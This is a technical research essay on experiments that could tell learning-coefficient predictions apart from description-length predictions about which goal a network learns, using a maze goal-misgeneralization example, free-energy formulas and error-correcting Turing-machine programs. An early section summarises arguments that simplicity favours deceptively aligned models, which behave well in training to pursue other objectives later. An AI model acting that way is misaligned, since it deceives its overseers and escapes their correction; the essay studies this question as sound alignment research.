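# Experiments that could separate learning-coefficient from description-length predictions about learned goals

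## Two meanings of "simple" for a learned goal

A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until its outputs fit the examples in its training data. More than one rule usually fits those examples. Researchers often use simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simpler rules, to predict which one the network will learn. AI safety researchers use the same reasoning to predict an agent's goals, meaning what it will pursue after training.

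*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese were always there, an agent with the goal "reach the cheese" and an agent with the goal "go to the corner" would head for the same square and collect the same reward in every training maze, so no amount of such training could distinguish the two goals. The agents would behave differently if the cheese were somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an early version of the experiment, in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

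"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that agrees with the intended goal in all or most of training but departs from it elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy (every rule for choosing moves) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. When all the training mazes are of this kind, an optimal corner-seeker and an optimal cheese-seeker are training-equivalent solutions, which do equally well on every training input and differ only on other inputs. Adding a few distinguishing mazes may not help. If their share of training is no larger than the shortfall in reward allowed to an imperfect optimiser, some policy that counts as near-optimal still pursues the proxy. This theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Which goal the agent acquires depends on inductive bias, a training procedure's tendency to find some of the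 solutions that fit rather than others.

### Simplicity in arguments about goals

Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contains a full argument of this type. It compares a model that has the objective its developers intended with a deceptively aligned one, which has a different objective and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that objective later. The two behave alike in training, so Hubinger considers which one inductive bias favours. In the argument, each model consists of a world model, a planner and an objective. Every candidate needs much the same world model and planner, so the difference in simplicity comes from the objective. If the intended objective is intricate, it takes many bits to write down, whereas a deceptive model can have any long-term objective, including a very short one. Hubinger therefore concludes that simplicity favours the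 deceptive model.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith doubts that the saving is large. A capable model already has concepts such as honesty in its world model, so its objective need only point to one of them. Even with 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. Hubinger and co-authors accept the premise that the model already has these concepts, and their measure in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is roughly "description complexity given a good world model". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) raises the more hopeful possibility that, when human feedback contains scattered errors, the simplest fit to it is the behaviour the developers intended.

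So people argue for both sides, mostly without numbers. When several motivations fit training about equally well, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* leaves the choice among them to "implicit priors". Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that qualitative arguments still dominate the debate over which traits training spreads.

Hubinger's talk uses "simplicity" in two senses. It first means the length of the code that would write down a model's algorithm, and soon afterwards how much one has to "aim" to hit a model in the space of all possible models. The first sense describes a program, while the second describes a region of that space. Carlsmith separates two similar ideas, "re-writing simplicity" (the length of the program if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in, say, Python) and "parameter simplicity" (how many of its weights the network uses), and notes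 that Hubinger does not always distinguish them. Other work uses only the region sense. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one as two neighbourhoods in weight space, and asks which one learning would favour.

The maze shows why the choice matters. "Go to the corner" is plausibly the shorter instruction, since it needs no account of what cheese looks like. But a corner-seeker must still find its way around walls, and the length of the instruction does not determine whether the weights that do this tolerate more or less disturbance than a cheese-seeker's weights.

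### The learning coefficient

Write w for the full list of a network's weights and L(w) for its loss, the average error over the training distribution, which is the source of the training examples. (For an agent that learns from reward, regret, the shortfall from the best attainable reward, takes the place of loss. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, prove that the theory carries over and test it in a cheese gridworld.) Around a solution w*, gather all the weights whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent that fixes how fast:

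V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Three tiny losses, each with its minimum at zero, show the exponent at work.

| Loss | Weights with loss below ε | V(ε) | λ | V at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | interval from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ | interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | disc of radius ε^(1/2) | πε | 1 | 0.0003 |

At this tolerance, the weight in w⁴ can vary ten times as much as the weight in w². The last row is an area, so only its exponent can be compared directly with those of the two lengths. Cutting ε by a factor of 16 shrinks the three sets by factors of 4, 2 and 16, respectively. A lower λ means that the set shrinks more slowly as ε falls. The solution is then more degenerate, meaning that the weights can change more with little or no change in the loss, and in this sense it is simpler.

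λ depends on how many directions the loss constrains, and to what power. Steepness alone does not change it. The loss 100w² confines w to an interval ten times narrower than w² does, but the exponent is still 1/2 and only the constant c changes. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, the branch of statistics from which λ comes, described to Filan, in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a loss with ten weights that is a sum of only eight squares. Two weights are free, so λ is 8/2 = 4, whereas ten squares would have made it 5. Weights in networks can also be free in more complicated ways. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. From the origin, one can change either weight alone without raising the loss, but not both together, and λ is 1/4.

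Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the λ of the neighbourhood of one trained solution. The statistician Sumio Watanabe had earlier introduced a global coefficient, which covers the whole weight space. The exact law for V(ε) also includes the factor (−log ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is the multiplicity; this factor disappears when m = 1. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time the tolerance halves.

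The LLC depends on the training distribution, because the loss does. If a cheese-seeking network is trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, weights that matter only for finding cheese elsewhere can change without raising the loss, which can lower the LLC. Adding mazes with the cheese elsewhere constrains those weights and can raise the LLC again, even though the network's goal has stayed the same.

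### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient becomes a prediction by way of Bayesian learning. Begin with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over weights before any data. After n examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each w by exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on those examples, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. This is the posterior. The posterior weight of a region is the integral of that product over the region, and the region's free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the integral, so low free energy means high probability. Watanabe's formula, which Lau and colleagues adapt to the neighbourhood of a single solution w*, is

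F_n ≈ n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n

The first term measures inaccuracy. It grows in proportion to the amount of data, so with enough data even a small difference in loss outweighs the other terms. The second term measures complexity. With n examples, the posterior can distinguish weights whose losses differ by about 1/n. The weights near w* that it can't distinguish from w* therefore fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The smaller terms include −(m−1) log log n and a contribution from the prior.

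For training-equivalent solutions, the first terms cancel and the preference depends on λ. As an invented example, suppose the corner region has λ = 3 and the cheese region has λ = 4. Ignoring the smaller terms, the posterior odds in favor of the corner region are n to one, or a thousand to one after a thousand examples. If the cheese region had slightly lower loss, the corner region could still be favored at small sample sizes, up to a critical size n* above which the cheese region would be favored.

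All this concerns Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small changes to the weights, each tending to lower the loss on a few examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not end at the weights the posterior favours, though they consider the theory a useful guide in experiments so far. Murfet told Filan that there is currently no rigorous justification for applying results about Bayesian learning to SGD.

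### Kolmogorov complexity and the two-part code

In the other sense, a goal is "simple" if a short program can compute it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program, on a fixed machine, that computes f. This definition does not depend on training data. The program must give the right output on every input, so two goals that agree on all training mazes but differ elsewhere are different functions and can have different complexities.

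The machine does come into it. If machine A can imitate machine B by means of a program c bits long, then

K_A(f) ≤ K_B(f) + c

for every f, as Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, sets out for machines with limited time and memory, provided A has enough of both. Theorists often disregard c because it does not grow with f. Carlsmith is unsure that this is safe in arguments about goals, and the doubt looks right. On Carlsmith's own estimate the dispute is over 50 bits or so, which is about six characters of text, and an interpreter for one programming language written in another is far longer than that. A language with a built-in command for finding cheese and none for finding corners could reverse the order of the two maze goals. Anyone who predicts a learned goal from its description length has to fix the language first.

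Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable: no procedure returns K(f) for every f. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, in the account of *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), serves as a practical approximation. It replaces "all programs" with a code that someone can write out, and treats learning as the task of sending the data in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code the sender first transmits a hypothesis and then the data with the hypothesis as a guide:

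total length = length(hypothesis) + Σ log₂ (1 / probability the hypothesis gives to each data point)

A data point takes 0 bits to encode if the hypothesis gave it probability 1, and 3 bits if the hypothesis gave it probability 1/8. Several hypotheses may compute the same function, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses the length of the shortest one as the function's description length.

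Suppose "go to the corner" takes 20 bits and "reach the cheese" takes 50, and the data are the correct routes in 1,000 mazes. If the cheese is always in the corner, both rules predict every route, so the second part of the message is empty and the corner rule's message is 30 bits shorter, however many mazes there are. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze, the corner rule needs about 10 more bits to identify that maze and perhaps 5 to correct the route. Its total is then 35 bits, which is still shorter. With two such exceptions the messages are equally long, and with three the cheese rule's is shorter.

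By Kraft's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a code that gives a hypothesis ℓ bits corresponds to a prior that gives it probability 2^(−ℓ). Choosing a code therefore means choosing a prior, and we can choose one that favours the network's own weights.

### When volume is a description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make that choice. Their two-part code assigns shorter codewords to solutions that fill a larger volume of weight space. They prove that if the network can represent the source of the data exactly, and the examples are independent draws from it, the message exceeds the ideal length by λ log n to leading order. This is the complexity term of the free energy formula. To leading order, the learning coefficient and the description length in this code are therefore the same quantity, and no experiment could separate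 their predictions. Separating them requires a description length that doesn't depend on the network, such as rule length, which is the description length of the rule or goal itself in a fixed language, independent of the training data.

How far rule length and volume agree is an open theoretical question. Bushnaq compares a prior over weights with a prior over programs, using the volume of weights that reproduce a function on all possible inputs, whereas λ requires only a good average over the training distribution. Bushnaq guesses that a solution with a large volume in this stricter sense should have a fairly short program, because a program can simulate the network with only the extra length needed to describe its architecture. A short program probably does not imply a large volume for networks in general, since some architectures cannot run arbitrary programs. Transformers that reason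 in steps can, but Bushnaq has not found a proof that the implication holds even for them. If the guess is right, the two measures are most likely to disagree on short rules that occupy little weight space.

The broad order in which networks learn also doesn't distinguish the learning coefficient from description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives from two-part codes that a learner should rely on simple shortcuts while data are scarce and move to complex features as data accumulate. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks followed the same trajectory as optimal two-part compressors. The free energy formula suggests the same general order, from low λ and higher loss to high λ and lower loss. A network that starts with the corner and later learns about the cheese is therefore consistent with both accounts.

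## Choosing solutions on which the two measures disagree

If the shorter of two rules also has the lower learning coefficient, both theories predict that the network will learn it, and the experiment cannot tell them apart. The experimenter needs two rules that the measures rank in opposite orders. Theory narrows the search by ruling out some kinds of description length as rivals to the learning coefficient and by describing a way to make the longer of two programs more degenerate.

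### Where the measures agree

The code that Urdshals and colleagues fitted to the network's own weights gives λ over again, so it cannot serve as the rival. The way they built it shows why many practical measures of size can't either. The sender and the receiver both know the network's architecture. They agree on a finite grid of the probability distributions the network can express, fine enough that every such distribution lies within ε of a grid point. (Distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra message length per example from using the wrong distribution.) The codeword for a grid point has length

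log (volume of the whole weight space / volume of the weights within ε of the point)

If a quarter of the weight space lies within ε of the point, the codeword takes 2 bits. If only a millionth does, it takes about 20. A finer grid makes the data cheaper to send but the hypothesis dearer, and with n examples the best spacing is proportional to 1/n. The codeword then costs about λ log n, and in full the message exceeds the ideal length by

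λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is the multiplicity. The theorem asserts only that such a code exists, and other codes can give other lengths. But many practical measures of compressed size are close relatives of this one. By a less formal argument, Urdshals and colleagues estimate that a network with d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight if rounding is not to raise the loss by more than ε, and their compression experiments on language models broadly fit this. Someone who measures "description length" by rounding the weights until the network breaks is therefore taking another reading of λ.

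A description length can constrain λ even if it ignores the weights. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge proved this for Turing machines in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021). A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Its program is a table with one row for each pairing of internal state and symbol being read. The row gives the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move. Clift and colleagues replaced each of these entries with a probability distribution over its possible values, which turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space, like the weight space of a network.

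With N symbols and M states, a row has N − 1 alternative symbols, M − 1 alternative states and 2 alternative moves, or M + N adjustable numbers in all. Each of these can add at most 1/2 to λ, and rows that the program never uses add nothing. Hence

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) · c

where λ is the lowest learning coefficient among the solutions of the problem, and c is the smallest number of rows (states used times symbols used) with which any table can solve it. Clift and colleagues call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem.

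In this setting a short program guarantees a fairly low λ, but a low λ doesn't guarantee a short program, because program length gives only an upper bound on λ. In the problem detectA, for example, a machine must accept a string of As and Bs only if it contains an A. With three symbols (A, B and a blank) and two states, there are six rows and 30 adjustable numbers, and a program that needs all six rows has an upper bound of 15. Clift and colleagues found a 14-dimensional family of exact solutions, which lowers the bound to (30 − 14)/2 = 8. Their sampling estimates of λ ran from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the longest string allowed and the settings of the sampler. These estimates are rough, but they are far enough below 15 that a longer program could have a lower λ than a shorter one, since length depends only on how many symbols and states a program uses, while λ also depends on how it uses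 them.

For neural networks, the evidence of agreement is a statistical trend. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, according to the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper. Random weights favour simple functions exponentially. Seven inputs allow 128 input patterns and therefore 2^128 functions, so if random weights produced them all equally often, the same function would practically never come up twice. The bias exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions with complexity. Roughly 2^k functions take k bits to describe, and each has a probability of the order of 2^(−k). In practice, the compressibility of a function's list of outputs has to stand in for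 its Kolmogorov complexity. Louis (2021), an earlier talk with the same title, derived the bias by adapting the coding theorem, a result about the outputs of random programs.

Mingard and colleagues then combined this prior with a likelihood and accurately predicted which functions networks learn under SGD. This result gives some support for applying Bayesian arguments to ordinary training, at least at this small scale.

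The probability of a function under random weights is the share of weight space that computes it. In these networks, volume and program length therefore tend to rank functions in the same order, so an experimenter who picked two functions of very different complexity would probably get a useless pair. But the trend does not determine the order of any particular pair, and a share of weight space differs from λ, which is an exponent and depends on the training distribution. The prior also depends on the architecture. Mingard and colleagues varied the prior by moving their networks between an "ordered" and a "chaotic" regime, so two functions that make a useful pair in one network may not do so in another.

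### Programs that misread themselves

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) find that the ability to recover from errors can lower a program's λ without shortening the program. They also use Turing machine tables with noisy entries. Their main example is this program for detectA.

| Row | Situation | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on a blank, in reject | remains in reject |
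| 2 | on a blank, in accept | remains in accept |
| 3 | on an A, in reject | changes to accept |
| 4 | on an A, in accept | remains in accept |
| 5 | on a B, in reject | remains in reject and moves right |
| 6 | on a B, in accept | remains in accept |

In every row the machine writes back the symbol it has just read, and it moves only in the fifth row. It starts in the reject state on the first symbol. Given the string BA, it reads B, stays in reject and moves right. It then reads A and enters accept.

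A second machine, a universal Turing machine, runs this program by looking up rows of the table on a "description tape" and carrying them out. Suppose the lookup is noisy, so that the entry "accept" in the third row comes out as "reject" with a small probability w. The universal machine makes a new random draw each time it consults the entry, so the entry may come out right at one step and wrong at the next. Murfet and Troiani call the record of which draws came out wrong an error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes. The weight of the syndrome is the number of wrong draws, which is zero in a normal run.

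Many wrong draws do not change the final answer. Murfet and Troiani ran the program for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. A wrong draw of this one entry could reach the final answer by eight routes, which makes 48 combinations of route and string. The answer is wrong in only one of them, where the string is BA and the universal machine misreads the entry at the second step, just as it is about to accept.

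Let p be the probability of a wrong answer on a given input. Murfet and Troiani mix a little random noise into both the correct answers and the predictions, which makes the loss near a perfect program proportional to the average of p², up to constant factors that don't affect λ. λ therefore depends on how quickly p grows with w. If one wrong draw is enough to make the answer wrong, p grows like w and the loss like w², so λ = 1/2. If it takes two wrong draws, p grows like w² and the loss like w⁴, so λ = 1/4.

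It follows that two programs for the same function can differ in λ. As an invented example, let one program consult a certain entry once and use the result, and let a longer program consult it three times and go with the majority. Assume for now that the voting itself is free of noise. The probabilities of a wrong answer are

once: p = w

majority of three: p = 3w²(1 − w) + w³ ≈ 3w²

With no noise, the two programs give identical answers and have identical loss, but the learning coefficient λ for this direction is 1/2 for the short program and 1/4 for the voting program. If p² has to stay below 0.0001, the error rate in the entry can be up to 1% for the short program and almost 6% for the voting program. The short program is shorter because it has no instructions for repeating and counting, but the voting program has the lower λ, so the two measures favour different programs.

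Murfet and Troiani do not give a ready-made pair of this kind. They present a second program for detectA, one that Clift and colleagues found by sampling, but they compare the two programs only on the entry discussed above, where both have λ = 1/2.

### The bound for error-correcting programs

The same reasoning covers programs with many noisy entries. Call each possible misreading, such as "accept" read as "reject" in the third row, an error direction, and suppose that the experimenter allows noise in d of these directions and none in the others. The program corrects C errors if no combination of C or fewer wrong draws, in the allowed directions, changes its answer on any training input. Murfet and Troiani prove a bound on λ for such programs with a tool from algebraic geometry, the Newton polyhedron. A more elementary argument about volume also yields it:

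1. Suppose that each of the d error probabilities is at most r. A wrong answer needs at least C + 1 wrong draws, so its probability is at most a constant times r^(C+1).
2. The loss goes as the square of that probability, so it is at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)).
3. The loss therefore stays below ε as long as r is below a constant times ε^(1/(2(C+1))).
4. The settings that meet this condition fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length r. Its volume is r^d, or a constant times ε^(d/(2(C+1))).

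The low-loss region contains this cube, so for small ε its volume can't shrink any faster than the cube's does. Hence

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

A program that corrects nothing has C = 0 and the familiar ceiling d/2.

The detectA program has 30 error directions, five for each row. Murfet and Troiani checked each direction and found that in 24 of them a single wrong draw never changes the answer on the six strings. If noise is allowed only in those 24 directions, then d = 24, C = 1, and the ceiling is 24/4 = 6 instead of 12. Halving the tolerance ε divides the low-loss volume by 4,096 if λ is 12 and by 64 if λ is 6. The program can still fail when two errors occur together. On the string A, it gives the wrong answer if it writes B over the A in the third row and then misreads "accept" as "reject" in the sixth.

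This tolerance comes mostly from many entries having little chance to affect the result, rather than from error correction. The machine never starts on a blank or in the accept state, and the run ends after two steps. More steps or longer strings could make some of these entries matter. A low λ can reflect disuse on the training inputs as well as redundancy, so an experimenter who wants a stable difference between two solutions should find out which is responsible.

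A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the restricted space in which the other directions are free of noise. If noise can affect every state the program writes, it can affect the last one, which no later step can correct. The error-correcting mechanism is also part of the program, and Murfet and Troiani caution that the extra rows it needs can affect λ. They add that simple majority voting may help when the voting mechanism is protected.

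By the volume argument, an unprotected mechanism raises the ceiling on λ. Suppose a program corrects single errors in 24 directions but has k further directions, in its voting rows, where a single error changes the answer. Each of those k error probabilities must stay below a constant times ε^(1/2), which adds 1/2 to the ceiling, so the total is 6 + k/2. This is less than 12 only if k is less than 12. A lower ceiling doesn't prove a lower λ, because the λ of the program without correction might already be well below its own ceiling. That λ equals d/2 if the program's error directions all affect the answers in linearly independent ways, so that no combination of changes cancels out. The detectA program is far from meeting this condition, because its loss curves upward to second order in only four of the 30 directions.

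λ also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine one with a built-in lookup table that recognises part of a program and jumps straight to the answer. The structure of the skipped part then leaves no trace in the geometry. For Kolmogorov complexity, a change of machine costs at most an additive constant, but they know of no comparable theorem for the geometry that determines λ. In a neural network the architecture has the role of the machine, so a pair of rules that conflicts in a transformer may not conflict in another kind of network.

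We don't know whether anything like this bound holds for neural networks. Murfet and Troiani suggest only that the geometry of the loss may encode a network's internal structure as it does a program's. The result still hints that a good pair would be a longer rule that the network can compute in several overlapping ways and a shorter rule that depends on a few exact steps.

### Agreement in training and agreement everywhere

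The programs for detectA compute the same function, but two goals are different functions that happen to agree on the training inputs. Bushnaq has derived an error bound for Bayesian learning that takes the other inputs into account. Ordinary singular learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Bushnaq's bound drops that assumption for the inputs, so it still holds when they change after training. For any choice of weights w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's total error over N predictions, in bits, satisfies

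total error ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total error of w* itself

Here C(w*, ε) is a description length, unrelated to the number of corrected errors. It is −log₂ of the fraction of a large box in weight space where the weights give log-probabilities within ε of those of w* on every possible input. If that fraction is 1/1,024, C(w*, ε) is 10 bits. With 1,000 predictions and ε = 0.001, the middle term adds 1 bit, so the learner does at most 11 bits worse than w*.

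The volume behind λ has a laxer entry condition. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, it still includes a cheese-seeking network that has lost the ability to spot cheese elsewhere, whereas Bushnaq's volume excludes that network. For a w* that fits the training data, Bushnaq's volume is therefore the smaller of the two, and the description length C(w*, ε) the larger. (Bushnaq's post guesses the opposite order for the description lengths, which looks like a slip.)

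An experiment on goals must account for this difference. Suppose small changes to the weights can turn a network that seeks cheese into one that seeks the corner without increasing training loss. Then both goals occur in the same low-loss neighbourhood, and a low λ there gives no reason to expect one over the other. λ predicts a goal only if most networks in the neighbourhood have that goal.

Two conjectures make Bushnaq's guesses about volume and program length precise. Each compares a Bayesian learner over network weights with one over programs that have limited time and memory.

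- Conjecture 1: for any network w*, the program learner's total error is at most C(w*, ε), plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus some terms for numerical precision and the error of w* itself. A function that fills a large volume of weight space would then be easy for the program learner as well.
- Conjecture 2: for any program, the network learner's total error is at most the length of the program, plus the cost in bits of setting up a program-running machine in the network's weights, plus a term for precision and the error of the program itself. A short program would then be easy for the network learner.

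Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 1 is the likely one. Spare weights are the obstacle to proving Conjecture 2 for transformers. They must not disturb the simulated program whatever values they take, and Bushnaq's constructions so far achieve this only by multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. Such a factor could reverse the ranking of two rules. If it were 2, a 20-bit rule might fill as little of the weight space as 40 bits would imply, and a 30-bit rule could fill more.

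Even if both conjectures are true, a decisive experiment is still possible because of the constants. Describing the architecture, or a machine inside the weights that runs programs, could easily take more bits than the few dozen that may separate two goals. If the conjectures hold, the two measures must therefore agree on large differences in complexity but could disagree on small ones. This makes a pair whose rule lengths differ by many thousands of bits a poor choice.

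The voting program is not a counterexample to Conjecture 1. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function, and the voting program computes the same function as the shorter program, so the shorter program's length sets the limit. An experiment on goals therefore has to compare the rule lengths of two functions with the learning coefficients of the networks that implement them.

### A checklist for choosing the pair

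1. The two rules are training-equivalent, as two rules for classifying strings of brackets might be, and give clearly different outputs on a test set chosen in advance. If the trained networks still differ slightly in training loss, that difference should be small compared with the gap in λ times (log n)/n. For a gap of 1 and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.007 per example.

2. The rule lengths come from a language that the experimenter fixed before training and that makes no use of the network's weights. The size of the compressed network won't do. The order of the two lengths should also survive a switch to another reasonable language.

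3. The longer rule has the lower λ in the architecture that the experiment will use. Ceilings such as ½(M + N)c and d/(2(C + 1)) can suggest where to look, but only estimates of λ itself can confirm the order.

4. Those estimates use the ambiguous training data. To obtain a network that follows the less favoured rule, the experimenter may have to train it on additional, distinguishing examples. Leaving them in when estimating λ would change the answer.

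5. Each rule has had several chances to show a low λ. A network can carry out one rule in many ways, and with enough data the posterior weight of a rule comes mainly from its most degenerate version. The fair comparison is between the lowest values found for each rule.

6. The gap in λ is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. For detectA, the standard deviations that Clift and colleagues report run from about 1 to 3.5, which would hide a gap of 1. A wide gap also protects against the smaller terms in the free energy, which Murfet and Troiani expect to matter when the solutions are programs.

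7. Small changes to the weights that leave the training loss alone also leave the rule alone. The experimenter can check this by sampling weights near each solution and running them on the test set. If the samples switch from one rule to the other, the pair is unsuitable, however large the gap in λ.

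## Writing each theory's prediction as a number

Call the two solutions A and B. Three differences between them enter the predictions:

- Δλ = λ_B − λ_A, the gap in learning coefficients
- ΔK = K_B − K_A, the gap in rule lengths, in bits
- ΔL = L_A − L_B, the amount by which A's loss per example exceeds B's, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits)

A positive Δλ or ΔK favours A, and a positive ΔL favours B. When Δλ and ΔK have opposite signs, the theories predict different winners. But either theory could be right about the winner by chance, so an experimenter also needs to know how strong a preference each theory predicts and what should change it. In the examples below, A is the simpler solution by whichever measure is being discussed.

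### Equal loss

The odds of A over B are the ratio of their posterior weights, so the logarithm of the odds is the difference between their free energies. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, subtract one free energy formula from the other, which in the notation here gives

ln(odds of A over B) ≈ Δλ ln n − n ΔL

At equal loss the second term vanishes, and the odds are n^Δλ. They grow with the amount of data.

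The rule-length prediction starts from a prior that gives each rule a probability of 2^(−K). *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes how any prior over functions changes when the learner keeps only those with no training errors. Each remaining function f has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S. P(S) is the same for A and B, so their odds are still P(A)/P(B), or 2^ΔK. More data can eliminate other rules, but these odds don't change as long as A and B both fit.

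Suppose Δλ is 0.5 and ΔK is 5 bits. With 1,000 examples, both theories predict odds of about 32 to one. With 100,000 examples, the learning-coefficient prediction rises to about 316 to one, while the description-length prediction stays at 32 to one.

To measure these odds, an experimenter trains many networks from different random starts and counts how many follow each rule. This assumes that SGD finds each solution about as often as its posterior probability implies, which has not been proven. At 100,000 examples, the two theories predict that about 3 and 30 of every 1,000 networks will follow B. With only 100 networks, the predicted counts are 0.3 and 3, which are hard to tell apart, so a pair of rules with more even odds would be a better choice.

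The experimenter must also decide what n counts. In supervised learning, n is the size of the training set, so the experimenter must train a separate set of networks for each value of n. In reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues count every episode the agent has experienced, which is the number of episodes per training step times the number of steps. Their n therefore rises during training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

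Constant odds would count against the λ log n formula but not against every theory based on volume. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* uses a prior that comes from random weights, so P(f) is a share of weight space. The odds are still constant because the learner only has to classify each training example correctly, and weights that do so remain acceptable however many times the same examples are repeated. The log n term appears when the loss also penalises small deviations in the predicted probabilities, because more data then rules out smaller and smaller changes to the weights.

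### Unequal loss

If B fits slightly better, the odds are even at the critical sample size n*. Setting the log odds to zero gives

n*/ln n* = Δλ/ΔL

Elliott and colleagues derive the same equation with regret in place of loss. (It has a second root just above n = 1, where a formula for large n means nothing.)

For rule length, each example costs A an extra ΔL/ln 2 bits, and the switch comes when these costs add up to the ΔK bits that A saved at the start:

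n* = ΔK ln 2/ΔL

If ΔL is 0.01 nats and Δλ is 10, then n* = 1,000 ln n*. Solving this by iteration from a first guess of 10,000 gives an n* of about 9,100. With the same ΔL and a ΔK of 50 bits, n* is 50 × 0.693/0.01, or about 3,500.

| ΔL (nats) | n* if Δλ = 10 | n* if ΔK = 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,100 | 3,500 |
| 0.005 | 19,800 | 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 1,416,000 | 347,000 |

Halving ΔL multiplies n* by 2.17 under the learning-coefficient theory and by 2 under the description-length theory. Even a hundredfold cut gives factors of 155 and 100, and few experiments could locate the switch precisely enough over so wide a range to distinguish them. The values of n* don't help much either unless the experimenter has measured Δλ and ΔK independently, because the description-length theory would also have put the first switch at 9,100 if ΔK were 132 bits.

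Marty and colleagues ran a test of this kind with images of handwritten digits, in which a colour and a small watermark also helped to predict the label. They varied how reliable the cues were and how many watermark patterns the network had to memorise. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. This is good evidence for a trade-off between complexity and fit, but it doesn't favour rule length over the learning coefficient. A noisier colour cue raises ΔL, which brings the switch forward under both theories. More watermark patterns delay it if they raise either ΔK or Δλ, and they plausibly raise both. Besides, they measured description length by how much data their own networks needed to learn each cue. Unlike rule length, that quantity depends on the network and the training procedure.

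### Three sharper signatures

A better test changes something that affects one theory's prediction and leaves the other's alone. Rule length depends only on the rule and the language. The number of examples, their frequencies and the network's weights do not appear in its definition, so none of them can change ΔK. This suggests three signatures of the learning coefficient:

1. at equal loss, the odds depend on the amount of data
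2. the odds depend on the mix of training inputs, even if A and B agree on all of them
3. the odds depend on how a network implements a behaviour, even if the behaviour is the same

The odds grow with the amount of data, n, as n^Δλ. Testing this has a practical advantage over a test at unequal loss. If A and B give identical outputs on every training input, their losses are equal on every sample, so chance differences between samples do not add noise to the comparison.

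The mix of inputs matters because some inputs constrain a solution more than others. Suppose a new mix contains more of the inputs on which small changes to A's weights raise the loss, and that this multiplies the excess loss around A by k without changing the loss around B. The weights within ε of A's loss are now those that were within ε/k before, so their volume falls by a factor of k^λ_A. With k = 1.5 and λ_A = 10, the odds of A over B fall by a factor of about 58. Both rules still classify every training example correctly, and rule length predicts no change in the odds.

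Wang and Murfet turn this idea into a method, which they tried on networks that classify strings of brackets. For each training example, they estimate how much the LLC around a given solution would rise if the example made up slightly more of the data. This is the example's susceptibility at that solution. To steer training away from A, one adds examples with a much higher susceptibility at A than at B. Under simplifying assumptions, the most efficient small change to the data is proportional to the gap between the two susceptibilities.

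Wang and Murfet describe such changes as changes in the LLC, but the exact λ may stay the same. Murfet and Troiani use the fact that two losses have the same λ if each is at most a constant multiple of the other. If a solution fits every input as well as possible, changing the frequencies of a finite set of inputs, without adding or removing any, keeps the new excess loss within constant multiples of the old one, so λ doesn't change. An LLC estimate can still change, because it comes from a finite amount of data and a finite region around the solution. The prediction about the odds still holds, but it concerns volume at a finite tolerance. To change the exact exponent, an experimenter has to add or remove inputs.

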